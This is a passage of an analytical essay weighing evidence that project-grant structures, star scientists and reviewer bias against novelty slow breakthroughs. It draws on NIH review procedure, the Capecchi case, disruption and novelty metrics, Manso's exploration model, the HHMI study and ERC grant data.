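# Evidence that funding structures and dominant scientists slow scientific breakthroughs

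## The claim and what is needed to test it

Governments pay for a large share of academic research, and many distribute much of that money by competition. Scientists write proposals, other scientists score them, and a funding agency pays for those it judges best. Some economists, former officials and reformers hold that this system produces fewer breakthroughs than its scientists could achieve. If they are right, a government could get more major discoveries from the same people and budget by changing the rules, but otherwise it could spend years redesigning its grants for little gain.

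The claim combines three mechanisms, any of which could hold without the others. One is that short project grants discourage risky work. A project grant pays for a research plan that the scientist sets out in advance, usually for three to five years. Scientists need results from one grant to win the next, so they have reason to avoid experiments that will probably fail. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) described scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as subject to "short review cycles, pre-defined deliverables, and renewal policies unforgiving of failure". It contrasted these grants with investigator funding, such as that from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US charity, which supports chosen scientists for longer and leaves them free to change their plans.

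Dominant scientists may also deter newcomers. A star scientist, meaning a researcher in the top few percent by funding, citations or honours, often sits on the panels that score grants, edits journals and trains the people who later fill the field's posts. A newcomer with a competing approach then needs approval from the star or the star's associates. Newcomers may also be deterred without any gatekeeping, because a young researcher who sees one laboratory far ahead on a problem may choose a different one. Changing who sits on a panel would help only where gatekeeping is the cause. Economists have looked for deterrence by tracking subfields after a star dies.

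The remaining mechanism is that reviewers give lower scores to novel ideas, meaning those that combine topics, keywords or sources in unusual ways. Michael Lauer, who oversaw NIH's grants to outside researchers until retiring in 2025, took this view in Scientific American's *How to fix science* in 2026. Lauer argued that the grant system rests on false premises, including that scientists can predict what they will be doing years ahead and that reviewers can predict which projects will succeed. Lauer proposed replacing small individual grants with larger, longer ones.

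These mechanisms have to be tested with different evidence. If reviewers mark down novelty, the evidence is in the scores of bold proposals. If short grants discourage risk, scientists never write those proposals, and a study of scores will miss them, along with newcomers who stayed out of the field.

The rival explanation is that breakthroughs come from a very small number of exceptionally able scientists. On this view, most of these scientists already find money and a laboratory under the present rules, and others would make few breakthroughs under any rules. Reform would then change who holds which grant but have little effect on what anyone discovers, and getting more breakthroughs would require finding, training or attracting more exceptionally able people. Both views can be partly right, since able people may be scarce and institutions may still waste some of them, so the choice of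 policy depends on how much each problem contributes.

### How scientists win and renew a project grant

NIH is the largest funder of biomedical research in the United States, and most evidence on project grants comes from it. Its standard grant is the R01, which NIH's *Research Project (R01)* defines as support for "a discrete, specified, circumscribed project". An award normally lasts one to five years, divided into yearly budget periods.

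NIH (2026) described its review procedure in an August notice. The agency assigns each application to a panel of scientists called a study section. At least three members write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel generally discusses only the better-scoring half of its applications. After the discussion, every member scores the application, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages these scores into an overall impact score. An advisory council then does a second review, staff draw up a funding plan, and the director of the relevant institute makes the funding decision.

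Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, in force for applications due since January 2025, reviewers score the importance of the research, which includes its innovation, and separately its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the investigators and their institution, and only judge whether expertise and resources are sufficient. NIH made that change to reduce the influence of reputation, which bears on the worry about incumbents, the people and groups already dominant in a field. The criteria do not require reviewers to penalise risk. Where feasibility is uncertain, reviewers are to ask whether the uncertainty is "balanced by the potential for major advances". But they also assess the scientific background, such as prior literature or preliminary data, and a new idea is likely to have little of either, so reviewers could mark down novelty in applying these criteria.

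A scientist must compete again to renew an R01, and reviewers evaluate progress during the last funding period. Failing to renew the grant can close a laboratory. NIH (2026) calls scientists "at-risk investigators" if they have held a substantial award and will have no NIH funding next year unless they win a competing award this year.

NIH grants have become harder to win. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) counted 42,022 applications for R01s and equivalent grants and 5,471 awards, a success rate of 13.0%, down from 18.7% in 2024 and 21.6% in 2023. From 2024 to 2025, applications rose by 12.1% and awards fell by 21.8%. NIH attributed the fall in awards partly to paying for more awards up front instead of year by year. A lower success rate makes the consequences of a failed experiment worse for a scientist, so it makes the first mechanism more plausible. But it is not evidence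 that the applications NIH rejected were bolder or better than those it funded.

The weight given to the score is also changing. Some institutes used to publish a payline, a cutoff that told applicants which scores were likely to win funding. Thirteen directors and acting directors wrote in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives on Implementing the NIH Unified Funding* (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026) that the agency no longer allows paylines. Directors now weigh peer review alongside factors such as the institute's mission, career stage and geographic balance. In August 2026 NIH also proposed to stop releasing the final overall impact score, according to *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes* (Cobb, 2026). Applicants and programme staff would instead learn whether an application fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or the remainder. They would still receive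 the written critiques and the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria. With more discretion, directors could fund an unusual proposal with a middling score, or reject one with a good score. More discretion would also make research on the question harder, because economists have learned a good deal by comparing applicants just on either side of a cutoff.

### Mario Capecchi's 1980 application

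Reformers often illustrate the claim with the case of Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah. In *Gene Targeting*, he traced his method for altering chosen genes to 1977, when he was injecting DNA into the nuclei of living cells through very fine glass needles. He kept finding the injected copies joined head to tail in the chromosome. His laboratory showed that the cells were joining them by homologous recombination, an exchange between matching stretches of DNA. If a cell would make the same exchange between injected DNA and its own chromosome, a scientist could alter any chosen gene, a technique called gene targeting.

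In 1980 Capecchi asked NIH for money to test whether gene targeting was feasible in mammalian cells. The reviewers thought it very unlikely that the new DNA would ever find its matching sequence, and judged the experiments "not worthy of pursuit". They had some reason for doubt, since the DNA had to find one short sequence among about three billion base pairs. Capecchi also expected successes to be rare, and *A Personal View of Gene Targeting* explains how he designed the test around that. He would put a defective copy of a gene into the chromosome, inject a second copy with a different defect, and then select for cells that had made one working gene out of the two, so that even a very rare success would show up as a living colony.

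By 1984 the method worked in cultured cells. Capecchi applied to NIH again, and the new critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies. In Smith's interview that day, *Mario R. Capecchi* (2007), he said the first grant had failed on this point because the reviewers "didn't think it was possible".

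NIH funded Capecchi's 1980 application for its other aims, a fact left out of the usual short account that NIH rejected Nobel-winning work. *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience*, from the Good Science Project, quotes Capecchi recalling that he put almost all his effort into the project the reviewers disliked. Without strong data within four years, he would have lost his NIH funding. The threat that is supposed to discourage risky work was therefore real, but Capecchi took the risk anyway, using money NIH had awarded for something else. NIH (2007) could fairly point out that it had supported him since 1968 and Smithies since 1973. Smithies, working separately, reported targeting a human gene in cultured cells in 1985, so if Capecchi had obeyed the reviewers, the method might have been delayed by some years rather than lost.

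Even without those complications, the story could not support a general claim. People tell it because the project succeeded. A scientist who ignored similar advice in 1980, spent four years on a hopeless idea and lost the laboratory would not have given a Nobel interview about it. People also rarely write about the reviewers who were right. Suppose that reviewers turn down 100 bold projects, of which 2 would have worked, and approve 100 others, of which 10 work. Those reviewers are choosing well, but there will still be two stories about good ideas they rejected. Judging them requires the success rates for both the rejected and the approved projects, including those that nobody remembers.

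More anecdotes do not fix this problem. The Good Science Project lists about twenty in an essay, including Katalin Karikó's early work on mRNA and Leroy Hood's automated DNA sequencer. It concedes that they might not represent the broader picture, though it doubts that. One entry carries a correction saying that the chemist Carolyn Bertozzi did have NIH money for her earlier Nobel-winning work. The essay proposes the right remedy, which is for independent scholars to collect notable projects that funders rejected and compare them with other applications from around the same time, using the original reviews where possible, to see whether anything visible then could have told them apart.

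### Separating who was chosen from what they received

Comparing whole groups avoids relying on a single story but introduces another problem. Suppose that scientists with investigator funding publish more top-percentile papers, those among the 1% most cited of their year, than scientists with project grants. Some of the gap may be a treatment effect, meaning a difference that the funding itself made by giving scientists the freedom to change plans. But the funder also picked these scientists, presumably for their promise, so some of the gap may be a selection effect, meaning that they would have done better on any kind of grant.

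Economists often try to separate the two with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. The table shows invented numbers of top-percentile papers per ten scientists over five years.

| Group | Before the award | After the award | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists who received investigator funding | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Scientists who stayed on project grants | 3 | 5 | +2 |
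| Gap between the groups | 3 | 5 | +2 |

Comparing the two groups only after the award shows a gap of 5 papers, but 3 of those reflect selection, because that gap existed before the award. Tracking only the funded scientists shows a rise of 4 papers, but the others' output rose by 2 without the award, perhaps because everybody gained experience. Subtracting 2 from 4 leaves an estimated treatment effect of 2 papers.

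The estimate assumes that, without the award, the funded scientists would have gained exactly as much as the others. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. A good selection committee tends to violate it by looking for scientists whose careers are already advancing. If the chosen scientists would have gained 3 papers anyway, the treatment effect is 1.

Both groups' output grew by two thirds. If output tends to grow in proportion to its starting level, the funded scientists would have reached 10 papers without the award, and the effect is zero. Depending on this assumption, the same four figures support either a sizeable benefit or none. Researchers reduce this ambiguity by comparing scientists with similar earlier records, because both calculations give the same answer when the groups start level. Azoulay and colleagues did this, using NIH grantees with similar accomplishments as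 their control group. However, matching on past papers cannot capture everything a committee knew, such as an exciting result that a candidate had described but not yet published.

The same reasoning applies to the other mechanisms, with a star scientist's death or a change in review rules replacing the award. The event must affect some scientists but not other, comparable ones.

### What it means for a constraint to bind

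A treatment effect above zero would show that institutions matter, but not that they matter more than talent. To compare the two, economists look for the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output most at the present margin. The binding constraint can change, because relieving one shortage can expose another.

A simple model can compare the effects of adding researchers and reforming institutions. Let *N* be the number of able researchers in a field, *p* the chance that each would make a breakthrough in a decade under ideal conditions, and *s* the share of those breakthroughs that the field's institutions allow to happen. The expected number of breakthroughs is then *N* × *p* × *s*. With 100 researchers, a 10% chance each and a share of 30%, the field gets 3 breakthroughs a decade. Ten more researchers of the same quality add 0.3. Raising the share from 30% to 40% adds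 1, and perfect institutions would add 7. If the share were already 90%, the same ten recruits would add 0.9, and reform could add at most 1. A real comparison would also need to include the cost of each change and the limits on funding, because if the number of grants is fixed, some of the recruits will only displace people who already hold one.

Researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend, have a practical interest in the answer. Some of them expect AI systems to become far more capable than people soon, and they want to know what would speed the field up. One option is to recruit and train more researchers, which raises *N*. A more speculative one is to enhance human intelligence biologically, which would raise *p*. Both would help less if institutions are the main constraint, because a few funders and established research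 programmes would still decide which ideas get a serious trial. If the shortage of able people is the tighter constraint, money is better spent on recruitment, and reforming grant-making would achieve little. Results from biomedicine can inform that judgement but not settle it, since much of alignment's money comes from philanthropies and AI companies, which do not choose projects the way an NIH panel does.

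## Choosing a measure of scientific breakthroughs

Using the formula *N* × *p* × *s* requires counting breakthroughs. Experts can agree on a few, usually decades later, but Nobel Prizes are too rare to show whether one kind of grant works better than another. Economists therefore use substitutes that can be computed for millions of papers: how often later papers cite a work, how unusual its mix of sources or keywords is, and whether later papers cite it instead of the work it built on. These substitutes often give different results, so whether a reform appears to succeed can depend on which one is used.

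### Top-percentile papers

Raw citation counts are a poor guide to change over time, because scientists now publish more papers and cite more sources in each. The figures in Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, put the threshold for the most cited 1% of papers at about 55 citations in 1965 and about 125 in 2005. Ranking each paper only against others from the same year, and preferably the same field, removes this problem. Counting only the top-ranked papers also focuses the measure on rare successes, whereas an average mostly reflects ordinary papers.

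1% of papers reach the top 1% every year, whether science is thriving or stagnating. Researchers can therefore use counts of top-percentile papers to compare scientists on different grants, but not to tell whether science as a whole has slowed.

Citations also measure how much other scientists use a paper, which is not quite the same as how much it changed their thinking. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, give the example of Marion Bradford's 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein, which is still among the most cited in molecular biology. They had a language model sort highly cited papers into theories, methods and findings. Findings made up 58% of papers with at least 300 citations but only 19% of those with at least 10,000. A discovery that scientists soon take for granted may therefore rank below a convenient laboratory technique. Fame could distort the ranking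 too. If scientists cite a star's paper more readily than an equally good one by a newcomer, a count of top-percentile papers will overstate the star's contribution.

### Novelty and late recognition

Researchers can score a paper's novelty as soon as it appears, and can even score a grant proposal, which has keywords but no citations. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) distinguishes novelty, which is fixed at publication, from impact, which depends on how other scientists respond. Studies it reviews looked for unusual combinations of journals, keywords, chemicals or concepts in the text. Some counted only pairs that had never appeared before, while others compared how often a pair appeared with how often it would appear by chance.

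Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, looked for new pairs of journals in the references of about 660,000 papers published in 2001. For each pair of journals that a paper cited, they checked whether any earlier paper since 1980 had cited both. About 89% of the papers had no new pair. A new pair counted for more if the two journals were seldom cited alongside the same other journals. One high-scoring paper identified how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. It cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, including one that joined *Gene Expression* to a psychiatry journal, and those nine put the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty.

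Wang and colleagues called the top 1% of papers in each field highly novel and followed their citations for 15 years. They compared these papers with papers that had no new pair, adjusting for field, number of references and number of authors. The highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited. If a paper with no new pair has a 1% chance of this, a highly novel paper has a chance of about 1.6%, so very few highly novel papers reach that level. The highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of being in the least cited tenth rather than the middle 80%.

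When Wang and colleagues counted citations for less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to be among the 1% most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and the gap kept growing. Moderately novel papers, which had a new pair but fell short of the top 1% for novelty, took at least nine years to show an advantage. Most of the gain came from citations in other fields. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited from outside their own field, but no significant advantage within it.

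Suppose a scientist publishes a highly novel paper in the third year of a five-year grant. When they apply for renewal, the paper will have had at most two years to collect citations, and reviewers who rely on citation counts will tend to rank it below conventional papers that it may later overtake. Short grants could therefore discourage novelty even if no reviewer disliked new ideas. If longer grants lead to more novel work, an evaluation that counts citations after three years could also make that reform look harmful. In an earlier summary of the research, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) advised evaluators to combine several indicators and to look beyond the usual two or three years.

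The study probably understates the risk of novel work, because it omits projects that never led to a paper. Wang and colleagues also counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years, which removed some dead ends. The 57% may reflect scientists' ability as well as the novelty of their work, if abler scientists are more willing to try unusual combinations.

Measures based on reference lists also miss some breakthroughs. Wang and colleagues point out that a new instrument or an unexpected observation can transform a field without any unusual combination of sources. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, a foundation of computer science, had seven references, all to mainstream works of mathematics and logic. It was conventional by the score that Li, Lin and Wu used. The opposite error is to mistake an unusual combination for a good one. They imagine a microwave oven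 with a built-in television, which would be novel but would replace neither appliance.

### The disruption index

The disruption index is meant to detect replacement. Its calculation sorts later papers into three groups. Let *a* be the number that cite only the work in question, *b* the number that cite both the work and at least one of its sources, and *c* the number that cite its sources but not the work itself. The score is then

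*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

and runs from −1 to 1. The reasoning is that if a work makes its sources obsolete, later scientists will stop citing them, so *a* will be large. If it extends those sources, scientists will go on citing them alongside it, so *b* will be large.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) illustrates the difference with two Nobel-winning papers, each cited more than a hundred times in its first five years. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62 because it displaced earlier models. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which turned existing theorems into a method for calculating the structure of electrons, scored −0.22. An important paper can therefore have a low score.

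For example, a hypothetical paper with *a* = 60, *b* = 30 and *c* = 10 has a score of (60 − 30) / 100 = 0.30. If scientists elsewhere start to write longer reference lists, and 100 more papers cite one of its sources for unrelated reasons, then *c* rises to 110 and the score falls to (60 − 30) / 200 = 0.15. The score halves even though the paper's own 90 citations haven't changed.

The index picks out some famous breakthroughs. Li, Lin and Wu used a survey in which 20 researchers nominated 190 papers as either disruptive or consolidating. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21, a score that would put a paper in the top 1% of their database, and the consolidating ones averaged −0.011. A randomly chosen disruptive paper would score higher than a randomly chosen consolidating one about 83% of the time. But people tend to nominate extreme and well-known cases, so this result is little evidence of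 how well the index works on the ordinary papers that make up most of any study.

Disruption scores and citation counts also rank papers differently. *Breaking down the relationship between academic impact and scientific disruption* (Li, Livan and Righi, 2023) compared the two measures in about 900,000 computer science papers and 1.2 million physics papers. The most cited papers tended not to be disruptive. The most disruptive papers were cited well above average in computer science but slightly below average in physics.

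### The dispute over falling disruption

Reformers often cite the 2023 study by Park and colleagues as evidence that science has become less disruptive. It covered about 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010. The average disruption score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Yet the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew rapidly. A constant number of breakthroughs from a much larger workforce would still be disappointing, but the reason may be that the remaining problems are harder. Park and colleagues suggested that funders offer riskier, longer awards to individuals, although they had not compared different kinds of grant.

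Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blamed the decline on faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, *b* and *c* are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such records were more common in the early decades. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from a chart in the 2023 study, but they still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline in papers' disruptiveness almost disappeared. They also checked 100 papers that a second database listed as having no references, and 93 did have them.

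In reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, argued that the second database was much worse than theirs. It had nearly three times as many records without references, and these included obituaries, editorials and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues inspected, 48 were also in Park and colleagues' database, which had recorded the references correctly for 45. Park and colleagues then applied their critics' statistical correction to the original data, and the score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, but far less than the original falls of 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences. Some of the difference comes from adjusting for other changes in citation habits. Disruption scores probably did decline, but much less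 than first reported.

Citation inflation, the other main objection, would remain even with better records. Petersen and colleagues found that the average reference list grew from 9 works in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s. A paper with more references is more likely to cite a very popular work, which increases *c* and pushes the score towards zero.

Park and colleagues answered that the decline persists when they adjust for the length of reference lists, and also when they leave *c* out of the formula. Without *c*, the invented paper scores 0.33 in both cases. Longer lists can still lower this score, because a scientist who cites more works is more likely to cite the paper's sources too, which moves a citation from *a* to *b*. To rule this out, Park and colleagues shuffled the citations at random and found no decline in the shuffled networks. But random links rarely connect a later paper to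 both a work and its sources, so the shuffled scores stayed close to the maximum of 1 and could show little decline however reference lists changed.

Some evidence suggests that longer reference lists don't fully explain the measured decline in disruption. Park and colleagues list studies that found rising disruption in young or fast-changing fields, such as AI and fetal surgery, even though reference lists have grown generally. They also found that the share of new word pairs in paper titles fell over time, but this is weaker evidence because new pairs become harder to find as titles accumulate.

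Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, a response to a 2026 paper in *Science* that linked falling disruption to an ageing scientific workforce. They argue that scientists cite for many reasons, so a shift in citations need not reflect a shift in ideas. A paper that only three later works cite, two of them without its sources, scores (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33, which is higher than the score of the invented paper with 90 citations. Using the *Science* paper's data, they calculated the share of each country's papers with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. They suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded systems may cite differently, for example by replacing international references with local ones.

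The country ranking is strong evidence against using the index to compare groups with different citation habits, but weaker evidence against using it to compare well-cited papers within one field and period, where habits vary less. Studies of newcomers still need care, because a scientist who arrives from another field may cite sources unfamiliar to the new field and attract readers who do the same.

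### How novelty and disruption relate

In December 2025 Li, Lin and Wu reported that, among 41 million papers published since 1965, those with more unusual combinations were on average less disruptive. This held in every broad field, period and team size that they examined. They argue that these novel papers usually carry an established idea into a new topic, while disruptive papers offer a better answer to an old question, as Turing did.

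They also compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the later journal article. When the references became more unusual between versions, disruption tended to fall slightly. This rules out the explanation that novel and disruptive papers come from different scientists, but longer reference lists may still explain the result. One work, for example, went from 11 references to 47. Adding references creates more chances for an unusual pair and tends to increase *b* and *c*, so novelty could rise and disruption fall without any change in the idea.

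The result also depends on how novelty is measured. Papers with unusual references tended to be less disruptive, but Wu (2025), in *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers*, found a different pattern using the full text of about 105,000 economics papers instead of their references. Papers whose content was far from all earlier work were more likely to be disruptive, and papers on fast-changing topics were more likely to be highly cited.

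Even the trend in novelty is uncertain. Park and colleagues found that combinations of references had become less novel since 1945, but Li, Lin and Wu used a version of the same measure on a different database and found that the number of highly novel papers was growing rapidly.

### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure to start with | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Did a kind of funding produce more major successes? | Top-percentile papers, ranked within field and year | Follow citations for about ten years, and count failures as well |
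| Did scientists avoid unusual ideas, or did reviewers mark them down? | Novelty of keywords, references or text | Check separately whether the unusual ideas worked |
| Did new work replace the work it built on? | Disruption index, within one field and period | Exclude records without references and papers with few citations, and repeat the test without *c* |
| Has science as a whole slowed? | None of these alone | Look for evidence from outside citation data, such as the number of researchers needed for each advance |

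Agreement between measures matters because their errors have different causes. A star scientist's fame can attract citations without making the scientist's references more unusual. Longer reference lists tend to raise novelty scores and lower disruption scores. If a new kind of grant leads to more top-percentile papers, higher novelty scores and higher disruption scores, neither source of error can easily explain all three results.

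Disagreement between measures can also be informative. If novelty rises but the number of top-percentile papers does not rise within ten years, scientists probably tried more risky ideas that failed. If top-percentile papers increase but novelty does not, the money may have helped scientists do more of what they were already doing well. A study is more convincing if the researchers chose their main measure before seeing the results, because with several to choose from, one may by chance favour the answer they hoped for.

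## Comparing long-term funding of scientists with project grants

Economists test whether short project grants discourage risky work by comparing scientists who have longer and freer support with similar scientists who do not. The best-known comparison involves investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and was made to test a theory about why people stay with methods they already know.

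*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the worker can exploit a familiar method, explore a new one or shirk. The familiar method has a known chance of success. The new one is less likely to succeed at first, but a single success would make it look better than the familiar method. Trying the new method therefore helps the worker decide which to use next. The worker can keep using it if it succeeds, or return to the familiar method after only one period if it fails. Manso notes that exploring becomes more attractive as the number of periods grows.

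An invented example shows how this applies to the length of a grant. A safe method succeeds half the time each year. A new method has a 30% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it succeeds only 10% of the time. Its chance of success in the first year is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

which is worse than the safe method. But a scientist can try it once and keep it only if it worked. After one success the method is probably a good one, and its chance of succeeding again is about 0.735. After a failure the scientist goes back to the safe method. Each later year then brings an expected

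0.34 × 0.735 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.58

successes, against 0.5 for a scientist who never tried the new method.

| Length of grant | Expected successes, safe method throughout | Expected successes, new method tried first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 2 years | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 years | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 years | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| 7 years | 3.50 | 3.82 |

More generally, let *p* be the safe method's chance of success, *m* the new method's chance in its first year, *q* its chance after one success, and *T* the number of years. Trying the new method first is better on average when

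*m* > *p* / (1 + (*T* − 1)(*q* − *p*))

Manso derived the two-period case. With the numbers above, the new method is worth trying on a two-year grant only if its chance of success in the first year is at least 40%. That threshold falls to 34% on a three-year grant and 26% on a five-year grant.

A longer grant helps only if the scientist keeps it after a bad start. If the funder stops paying after a first-year failure, a scientist can expect 1.34 successes over five years with the new method and 1.50 with the safe one. The safe method then remains better however long the grant is. Freedom to change the plan also matters, because a scientist whose grant requires the new method for all five years can expect only 1.70 successes.

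Exploring also makes results more variable. In the example, it raises the chance of succeeding in all five years from 3% to 18%, and the chance of having at most one success from 19% to 25%. If investigator funding works as the theory predicts, scientists who receive it should have more big successes and more failures.

In Manso's model, the contract that best encourages exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, but it also rewards late success, so the model does not imply that funders should pay scientists unconditionally. Under this contract, someone who does badly and then well earns more than someone who does the reverse. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes people towards conventional methods. Manso was writing mainly about company managers, for whom the contract might combine share options that take years to mature with a payment on dismissal. Ederer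 and Manso later tested the idea in a laboratory and found that people who were rewarded for late success and not penalised for early failure explored more. This supports the theory about incentives, but the experiment was short and participants did not risk losing a laboratory or a career, as scientists can.

### The HHMI comparison

Azoulay and colleagues, including Manso, compared 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and held NIH grants. HHMI's terms resembled the contract in Manso's model. Investigators believed that their first review was lenient and that reviewers mainly looked for new and uncertain projects. The second review depended much more on performance. Investigators who failed a review received two more years of money while they sought other funding. The blog Nintil, in a critique of the study, puts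 HHMI's renewal rate above 80% and the median length of support at 16 years. NIH grantees' chance of renewal started at about 30%.

HHMI and NIH terms differed less in length than the study suggested. Azoulay and colleagues described a typical NIH grant as lasting three years, but Nintil points out that fewer than a tenth of R01s, NIH's standard project grants, are that short. The three-year figure came from pooling grants made between 1960 and 2002. In the worked example, exploring becomes worthwhile at three years, and five years is well past that point. If most R01s last about five years, HHMI's advantage more likely comes from its lenient first review and freedom to change plans than from the length of a single term.

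Before their appointment, HHMI's scientists already had an average of 2.3 times as many top-percentile papers as the prize winners. To make the groups more alike, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from their gender, degree, career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding and number of high-impact papers as an independent researcher. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI's appointees. In the standard version of this method, each control scientist is weighted in proportion to their odds of appointment, so one with a 50% chance counts four times as much as one with a 20% chance. Azoulay and colleagues then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

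Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI's support raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of top-percentile papers by 96%, and of flops by 35%. A flop was a paper that drew fewer citations, allowing for its age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. They gave particular weight to the flops because merely picking rising stars could explain the extra successes, but not obviously the extra failures.

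The 35% rise in flops is not strong evidence of greater risk-taking. Scientists who publish 39% more papers of the same mixed quality will also publish about 39% more flops, so the share of flops hardly changed, while the share of top-percentile papers rose by about two fifths (1.96 / 1.39 = 1.41). The nearly constant share of flops still counts slightly against the view that HHMI picked people who were about to improve, since that share should then have fallen.

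Changes in research topics provide more direct evidence. After appointment, HHMI investigators used newer keywords than the control group and moved further from the keywords of their own earlier papers. A wider range of journals also cited their work. But the shift towards newer keywords was only about ten days (0.027 years) by Nintil's estimate, and it was not statistically significant in the more conventional of the study's calculations. The evidence that HHMI investigators changed topics is therefore better than the evidence that they chose newer ones.

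In the 2009 draft, Azoulay and colleagues used a second control group of 92 scientists with NIH's MERIT awards, according to MIT News. These awards let NIH extend a successful grant without a new competition. The differences between HHMI investigators and this group were smaller and imprecisely estimated. A smaller gap would be expected if secure funding improves research, because MERIT awardees already had some of the security that HHMI offered. But it would be equally expected if HHMI's apparent effect came from choosing better scientists, because NIH had also picked MERIT awardees for their strong records.

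### Whether HHMI chose scientists who would have improved anyway

HHMI's judges looked for scientists who had become independent of their mentors, and they interviewed candidates in the later stages of selection. The weighting method works only if the model includes every factor that both influenced the judges and predicts later success. Nintil reports that the model explained only 16% of the variation in who was appointed, and argues that nobody could identify future HHMI investigators from a table of the traits it used.

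The low figure is a problem if the 84% that the model doesn't explain reflects good judgement, which seems likely because interviews are meant to judge promise. If HHMI had instead chosen scientists at random, the model would have explained nothing and the comparison would have been excellent.

Azoulay and colleagues answered several versions of this objection. Adventurous scientists could not apply to HHMI themselves, because universities had to nominate them and each could put forward only a few. Nintil replies that universities know what HHMI likes and will nominate accordingly. Azoulay and colleagues also argued that HHMI's judges were unlikely to be better than the prize judges at spotting scientists who were about to branch out, because HHMI investigators and prize winners had similarly novel topics before the appointments and similar people sat on both selection committees. They acknowledged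 that they could not exclude a subtler form of selection, in which elite judges recognise people about to make major advances.

Weighting can also create bias. Some prize winners will have looked similar to HHMI investigators because of a lucky run of highly cited papers, and the method gives those scientists extra weight. When their luck ends, the control group's output falls, which makes HHMI's effect look larger than it is. Nintil compares this to choosing investment managers by their last five years of returns, which selects both the skilled and the lucky. In the study's chart, the control group's output of top-percentile papers did fall after the appointments, while HHMI investigators' output kept rising, as it had before the appointments.

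The size of the effect also depends on how it is calculated. The 96% figure comes from a calculation that Azoulay and colleagues considered more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment. Their more conventional difference-in-differences estimate was 43%. Either would be a large benefit, but people who cite the study nearly always give the higher figure.

A few people may account for much of the result. Going by Nintil's figures, HHMI investigators averaged about 21 top-percentile papers over their careers and the prize winners about 8. One HHMI investigator had 144, roughly a tenth of the group's total, while the highest count among the 393 prize winners was 38. The estimate could therefore have been quite different for investigators appointed in other years.

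Even a perfect comparison could not show which of HHMI's terms mattered. HHMI gave its investigators about $1 million a year by Nintil's estimate, along with prestige that attracts strong students and postdoctoral researchers. HHMI laboratories trained about five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the control laboratories. If the best young scientists sought out HHMI laboratories, they may have produced some of the extra top-percentile papers. The money and recruits could have raised output even under a fixed project plan reviewed every three years.

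### The European Research Council's grants

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. Its grants provide a test of funding because researchers can follow the applicants who lost as well as those who won. The grants last five years and average about €2 million. Applicants propose their own topic, and winners have considerable freedom in how they pursue it. An ERC grant therefore falls between a project grant and investigator funding. Between 2007 and 2013, about a tenth of applications succeeded.

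In *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), Veugelers, Wang and Stephan asked whether the ERC chose scientists who had done novel work and whether its grants led them to do more. As in their earlier work, they measured novelty by new pairs of journals in a paper's references. About 14% of applicants had published at least one paper in the most novel 1% of its field in the previous five years. The working-paper version, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), drew on 10,036 applications.

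The raw success rates showed no strong bias against scientists with a highly novel paper. But those scientists were more likely than others to have a highly cited paper, which greatly improves an applicant's chances. Among applicants with the same field, country, career stage, gender and number of publications, those with a highly novel paper did worse. The table converts the working paper's estimates into chances of success, assuming a 10% chance for an applicant with neither kind of paper.

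| Applicant's record | No highly cited paper | At least one highly cited paper |
|---|---|---|
| No highly novel paper | 10% | 20% |
| At least one highly novel paper | 7% | 15% |

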